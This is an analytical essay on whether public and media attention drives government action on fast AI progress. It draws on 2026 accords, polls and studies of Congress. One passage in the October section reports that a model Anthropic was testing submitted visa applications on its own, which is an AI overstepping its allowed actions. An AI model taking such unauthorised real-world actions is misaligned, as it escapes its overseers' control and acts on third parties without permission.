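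The other step was a safety accord signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that Trump wanted "tremendous self-regulation", while Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. It came six days after the Security Council meeting, which is a short time to negotiate with six companies, so the talks had probably begun earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic were also issuing warnings as well as making promises, and their executives could privately press the White House for an accord they wanted, regardless of news coverage.

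Officials explained more clearly what prompted their next move. The White House had set up an AI task force, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported on 13 October that an incident at Anthropic had spurred the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. Two days later, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

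So a minor incident produced a quick response, after years of warnings about much worse things that might happen. The State Department handles visas, so its officials could have learned of the incident without journalists. The spokesman's account is therefore better evidence that the incident prompted the response than that news coverage did.

### November 2026

On 9 November President Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, most of them by video, at a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives the full text and lists nine countries and nine companies as signers. Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and leaves out the Japanese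 company Sakana AI. By either count, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The companies promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support testing by independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone was to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. Google and Meta were absent from Paris, but they had already made promises in the accord they signed with Washington in September. They may care more about their relationship with the American government.

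Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a system for testing models and basic requirements for oversight. The summit's call to action urged investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, which few governments would oppose.

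Guterres repeated the appeal to the Security Council the next day. He argued that AI was changing societies and security faster than institutions could adapt (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He cannot make governments negotiate, so his appeal was another warning rather than a decision.

Also on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for the American news site Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest models they had built. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow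 its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

Unlike the letters of 2023, this was a report that companies had already built systems their own staff considered unsafe. It also described a disagreement among insiders, the kind of dispute journalists readily cover. But readers could not see the models, and there were no victims to film.

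On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the September accord. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each of the six companies has agreed to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

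| 2026 | Decision | Level on Gowing's scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 June | The United States asks for early access to frontier models | Tactical |
| 29 September | Federal agencies must say "Super Intelligence" | Cosmetic |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord on safety | Cosmetic until it had dates |
| 9 November | Nine countries sign the Paris Call | Cosmetic unless they carry it out |
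| 3 December | The White House announces dates for the accord | Tactical if the companies keep to them |

The announcement came nine days after the Axios report, but the companies had accepted the underlying commitments two months earlier. At most, the report sped up a step that was already due or made the dates firmer. Records of when the task force called the meeting and first proposed the deadlines would help show whether it had any effect. If both happened before 24 November, the report cannot have prompted either. The Paris Call came before both the Axios report and Guterres's appeal, so neither can have prompted it.

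By early December, governments had settled on voluntary measures and a few state laws about disclosure and audits. No government had announced a limit on the speed of AI development, and there was no sign of the agreement on red lines that experts wanted by the end of the year. It is too soon to say what the November warnings will achieve, since the year that Guterres gave governments runs until November 2027. The American deadlines leave the most important matter open, because the companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December but nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

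## What public attention can and cannot do about fast AI progress

People who want governments to slow AI development have to turn public attention into government decisions, much as aid officials did in 1992. Five findings from the intervention cases bear on whether they can, though some apply to AI much better than others. Coverage influences governments most when they have no settled policy, journalists take their cues from officials, governments adopt cheap and visible measures first, harm that nobody can film gets little coverage, and attention fades before governments finish making slow decisions.

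### Undecided governments and the people journalists follow

Robinson's rule that coverage matters most when a government is undecided fits AI policy fairly well. Britain and the United States acted in 2023, when neither had a policy on frontier models. The warnings of 2025 did not move the Trump administration, which already had one.

Many voters have not settled on a party to trust with AI. A September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, found that 39 per cent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, while those who chose a party split almost evenly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). According to Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed*, 51 per cent agreed with neither party's approach.

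But Robinson meant disagreement inside the executive, and a president can be sure of a policy that most people distrust. The administration also changed course in June 2026, apparently because models had become good at hacking, so a government can change a firm policy even when coverage plays little part. The rule is a reasonable guide to where attention will achieve most, probably in state legislatures and in countries that have not yet taken a position, but it does not predict well when a government with a firm policy will change its mind.

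Indexing fits AI less well. National coverage of California's SB 1047 followed a political fight, but a product, ChatGPT, set off the big surge in AI news, academics led the debate in Swedish newspapers, and the Axios report of November 2026 came from company employees. Reporters depend on companies for access to unreleased models, much as they depend on armies for access to the front. They may therefore follow the range of views in the industry as well as in Congress. If so, a public quarrel between laboratories could produce critical coverage even while politicians agree. This is a guess from a few episodes, and nobody has matched AI stories to official statements day by day, as Mermin did for Somalia.

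### Cheap measures and harm that nobody can film

The finding about low-commitment measures is the safest to apply to AI, because it fits almost everything governments have done so far. The pattern also appears in disaster relief, where the evidence that coverage changes decisions is strongest. Still, governments would probably begin with such measures even if no journalist had written about AI, so the pattern shows what is likely to follow public attention without showing that attention caused it.

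The European Union's AI Act is the main exception. It places binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, with other uses of AI in mind. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models while chatbots were in the news, and agreed on the text in December 2023. Attention seems to have widened a demanding law, but only because legislators were already working on one.

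No camera can show the loss of control over AI, and the news has given it little space, but governments may still act on a danger without pictures. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and the United States banned most of those uses in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Satellite images then made the danger easy to show, and governments signed a treaty limiting the gases in 1987. Substitutes for the gases in spray cans were cheap, which probably mattered as much as the warning.

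A demonstration can also make a danger vivid, as the imitated voice did for President Biden. People who warn about AI can therefore partly make up for their lack of film.

Political scientists call an event that removes this handicap all at once a "focusing event." Thomas Birkland defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 is a typical example. Officials responded quickly to the AI model that submitted visa applications in 2026, but it hurt nobody and was hardly a focusing event for the public.

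Waiting for a focusing event is a poor plan. The American towns Magontier studied built storm defences only after a storm, but they could count on surviving the first one. People who fear losing control of AI think the first serious accident might be too large to recover from. An event also draws attention to the kind of harm it caused. After a large cyberattack, a legislature would probably write rules about cyberattacks, which might not slow AI progress.

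### The issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs, an American economist, described how public interest in domestic problems rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay of 1972. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem that the public has not noticed.
2. Some event causes alarm, along with confidence that the country can solve the problem.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
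4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but agencies and programmes that began during the alarm often carry on.

The AI summits look like an example of this. The alarm at Bletchley was gone by the Paris meeting, but Britain's testing institute continued its work.

Downs expected the cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, have causes that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are too dull to hold an audience. AI meets the first two conditions, since it has so far done serious harm to few people and brings large benefits to its users and to some very rich companies. But it isn't dull, because each new model gives reporters something to write about. Although single warnings fade quickly, public interest in AI as a whole has lasted. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January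 that AI had risen in importance to the public more than any other issue over the past year. This was more than three years after ChatGPT's release, when, under Downs's cycle, the public might have become bored.

The table compares the length of some news waves with the time that laws take and the intervals between models.

| Process | Dates | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rwandan refugees lead the television news | July to August 1994 | Two to three weeks |
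| Articles on hunger in Gaza fall from 81 a month to 2 | March to July 2024 | Four months |
| OpenAI goes from ChatGPT to GPT-4 | November 2022 to March 2023 | Three and a half months |
| Anthropic goes from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | May to November 2025 | Six months |
| New York's RAISE Act goes from introduction to signature | March to December 2025 | Nine months |
| California goes from Wiener's announcement to SB 53 | September 2023 to September 2025 | Two years |

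If an alarming story about AI had broken on the day legislators introduced the RAISE Act and lasted as long as the story of the Rwandan refugees, it would have ended in April, two months before the legislature voted. Coverage as long as that of hunger in Gaza would have lasted through the vote in June and ended in July. Governor Hochul would still have had five months to negotiate her changes with little coverage. While the bill was pending, Anthropic released Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

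The comparison with model releases depends on which releases count as major. GPT-5 came twenty-nine months after GPT-4, although OpenAI released several much more capable models in between. A law that places duties on developers, as New York's and California's do, also covers models built after it passes. Both laws passed, so a slow decision can still go through after the attention that helped start it has faded. Fading attention is more likely to harm a law's details than to stop it from passing, because legislators and governors settle many of those details after most people have stopped watching.

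### Concern about AI and its weight at the ballot box

A legislator may still act on an issue that has left the front page if voters seem likely to remember it. Polls on AI need careful reading here, because people can be worried about an issue (concern) without giving it much weight against other issues (salience), for example when they choose a candidate.

Public concern is high. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said "too quickly", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from the same week in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

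Salience is much lower, and the figure depends heavily on how the question is asked. An AP-NORC survey in October let people name several issues as among the most important to their vote. Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked for the country's two biggest issues. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts which one issue Congress should put first.

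| Question | Source | Share choosing AI | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Among the most important issues for your vote, October | EconoTimes | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| One of the two biggest national issues, June | Puck | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| The top priority for Congress, May | Navigator Research | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |

These polls surveyed different groups in different months, so they don't form a trend. But a third of Americans can call AI important to their vote while almost none rank it first, and a politician who has to choose between issues will care more about how many rank it first. On election day in November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for everything else, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

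In a survey of senior congressional staff for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 per cent thought that AI or data centres would be among the three issues that mattered most to voters, while 93 per cent chose the cost of living. British ministers hurried to help Ethiopia in 1984 because they expected a public reaction, but staff who expect almost no reaction on AI don't have that reason to hurry. Americans' support for stopping genocide in 1994 likewise gave politicians little reason to hurry.

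AI may matter more in later elections. Blue Rose Research ranked it only 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, but it was rising fastest. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 per cent of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI, though respondents give up nothing by saying so. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If that gap grows, a large national majority will put less pressure on Republican legislators.

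### How legislators vote when the news is elsewhere

When most voters don't follow an issue, the people who do have more influence over it. Vin Weber, a former Republican congressman, said that if nobody else cares much about a bill, "the special interest will get its way". Two groups of economists tested his claim by looking for days when unrelated events pushed politics out of the news, the method Eisensee and Strömberg had used to study disaster relief.

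Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, examined 666 votes in the House of Representatives between 2005 and 2018. For each vote, they inferred constituents' preferences from the interest groups tied to politically active local donors, then totalled the money each member had received from groups on the opposite side. Members voted with their constituents about 74 per cent of the time. An extra $11,000 or so from opposing groups was associated with an increase in votes against constituents of 8.3 percentage points on ordinary days and 20.8 points when a disaster, terrorist attack or mass shooting dominated the news. Money from groups that agreed with the constituents showed no such pattern.

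In *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018) studied only natural disasters, because a mass shooting can itself change what an interest group wants from Congress. After 200 American disasters, the evening news cut its political coverage for about three days. The correlation between interest groups' donations and members' votes more than doubled on the day of the disaster and the day after. It rose even among members from states the disaster had not touched, so damage at home does not fully explain the increase.

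Neither study shows that donors buy votes. Interest groups give to politicians who already agree with them, and Kaplan and colleagues point out that members may follow their personal convictions when fewer people are watching. Coverage on the first day fell by only about 0.6 minutes of a half-hour programme, which seems too little for anyone to react to. Kaplan and colleagues treat the drop as a sign of a wider loss of attention, including in local newspapers and conversation, but they did not measure that. The studies also disagree about whether party leaders reschedule bills. Balles and colleagues found signs that leaders brought forward controversial bills after a shock, though only under divided government, while Kaplan and colleagues found no rescheduling.

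In August 2025, some AI companies and their investors launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. It chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. Anthropic has funded a group on the other side. But if most voters want safety standards and much of the money goes to opposing them, this is the kind of conflict in which Balles and colleagues found that attention mattered.

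A 2025 vote in Congress suggests how this could work. In May the House passed a long budget bill that banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the ban. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups then campaigned against it, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Attention from organised opponents to one clause was enough, even if the public did not rank AI above the cost of living. Many senators, though, also had their own objections to overriding the states.

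Neither study looked at AI bills separately. Their results are fairly strong evidence that secrecy and distraction help well-funded interests in Congress, but weaker evidence that more news about AI in general would reduce the industry's influence. Voters might read a week of stories about a striking new model and learn nothing about how their representative voted.

### Why AI may differ from a distant war

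American viewers could avoid the war in Bosnia by turning off the television. More than a billion people use AI, and GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* describes it as a kitchen-table issue that affects prices, jobs and political power. People who lose work to AI or whose electricity bills rise don't need news coverage to know about it. They also have a representative in Washington who wants their vote, which Somalis and Bosnians did not.

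Local opposition to data centres shows how strong this can be. EconoTimes reports that 72 per cent of Americans would oppose one in their community. In a Gallup survey of registered voters in October 2026, 30 per cent called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47 per cent who said the same of the war with Iran. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, thinks public acceptance of AI is in doubt once a company wants to build a facility for it in a particular place. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also reports growing concern about AI's effects on the environment.

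This is the best reason to doubt the comparison with foreign crises. However, people who object to a data centre because of noise or water may be content if the company builds it somewhere else, and job losses may lead to retraining schemes. Either kind of pressure could slow AI development as a side effect, but a government can also satisfy it without looking at the most capable models. Familiarity with AI can also reduce concern. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to write letters may find it hard to believe that its successors are dangerous, and may not want the next version delayed.

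Regulating AI also puts no soldiers at risk, so leaders have no body-bag effect to fear. In this respect, measures such as audits and pre-release tests resemble disaster relief more than a ground war. But a halt to training could cost investors enormous sums, and it would achieve little unless other countries joined. Fear of falling behind China discourages leaders from acting, somewhat as fear of casualties did in the 1990s.

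### When attention makes things worse

Coverage of fast AI progress can persuade a government to speed it up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The story led the news for days, and technology shares fell sharply. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. The coverage gave supporters of a race a good argument, but it did not create his policy, since he had announced a $500 billion data-centre project the week before. A warning that machines will soon outperform people at almost everything can also be read as a reason to speed up, because it describes something very valuable.

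Attention can also produce rules in a hurry. Nine days after the letter of March 2023 that asked for a pause, Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy. It let the service return four weeks later, once OpenAI had added notices and an age check. These changes may have been worthwhile, but they did not address the letter's concern. Biden's order later that year applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers then found that they could improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answered a question, which a threshold based on training does not measure. Officials might not have foreseen this even with more time, so haste is only partly to blame. Still, the example suggests that a rule written at the height of alarm should include a date for revising it.

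How likely such damage is depends on what governments have ready. In a hurry, they use whatever they have, as Thatcher did with the air force in 1984.

### Public campaigns or direct persuasion

People who think AI is moving too fast disagree about whom to convince. In 2023 Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, argued for public campaigning on the grounds that most people were already open to slowing AI down, and that specialists who depend on good relations with laboratories and officials are badly placed to oppose them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for general readers and asked for an international halt. Officials are unlikely to propose a halt without strong public support, so in their view quiet lobbyists would ask for too little.

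Polls show that most people agree with the campaigners, and studies of Congress suggest that legislators behave differently when the public is watching. But only a few per cent of people consider the issue a top concern. Campaigners would have to raise that share and keep it up for as long as a bill takes to pass, while competing with concerns such as the price of groceries. They also cannot control which part of their message people act on.

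The alternative is to persuade officials directly and to have proposals ready. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that when a crisis comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed hundreds of people in and around the American government and similarly found that a policy usually changes when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political moment coincide, and that such a "policy window" soon closes.

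ControlAI, a London campaign group, reported in 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British lawmakers and that very few had been well informed about the risks. This is encouraging for people who believe in briefings, since informing lawmakers is easier than overcoming their opposition. The Czech ambassador who learned about Rwanda from Alison Des Forges is an earlier example of how much one trusted source can do. The European AI Act and California's SB 53 both show the value of having a text ready.

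AI companies are better than their critics at persuading officials directly. They have more money, more staff and models that officials want to see, so critics who rely on private meetings are competing where the industry is strongest. Warnings can also reach the right officials and still fail, as Nathaniel Raymond's warnings about El Fasher did in the British government. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027* with no visible result.

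The disagreement partly depends on why officials fail to act. If they don't understand the danger or have no workable proposal, briefings and draft laws should help. If they understand it and expect to lose something by acting, another briefing will change little, and campaigners have to make them expect to lose more by not acting. Britain's relationship with the United Arab Emirates was the second kind of obstacle. On AI, the lawmakers whom ControlAI met seem to have lacked information, while the White House in 2025 had plenty of it and preferred speed.

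The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, says that it educates both policymakers and the public. Its *New Polling* (2026) surveyed almost 4,000 likely voters in eight states and others in ten congressional districts, so the institute can show politicians what their own voters think. Such a poll can alert officials to concern they would otherwise never hear about, but it cannot make the issue matter more to voters. A politician who knows that only 1 per cent of voters rank AI as their top issue has little reason to fear losing the other voters over it.

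Campaign groups could test whether public campaigns or private briefings work better by experimenting in American state legislatures. A group could randomly assign legislators to get a public campaign in their district, a private briefing with a draft amendment, or neither, and then compare their votes. Legislators talk to one another, so what one of them received would also affect others, and success with a state disclosure law would not prove that the same approach could win a national limit on training. Even so, the experiment would provide better evidence than the handful of episodes both sides now argue from, in which campaigns, briefings and new models all arrived together.
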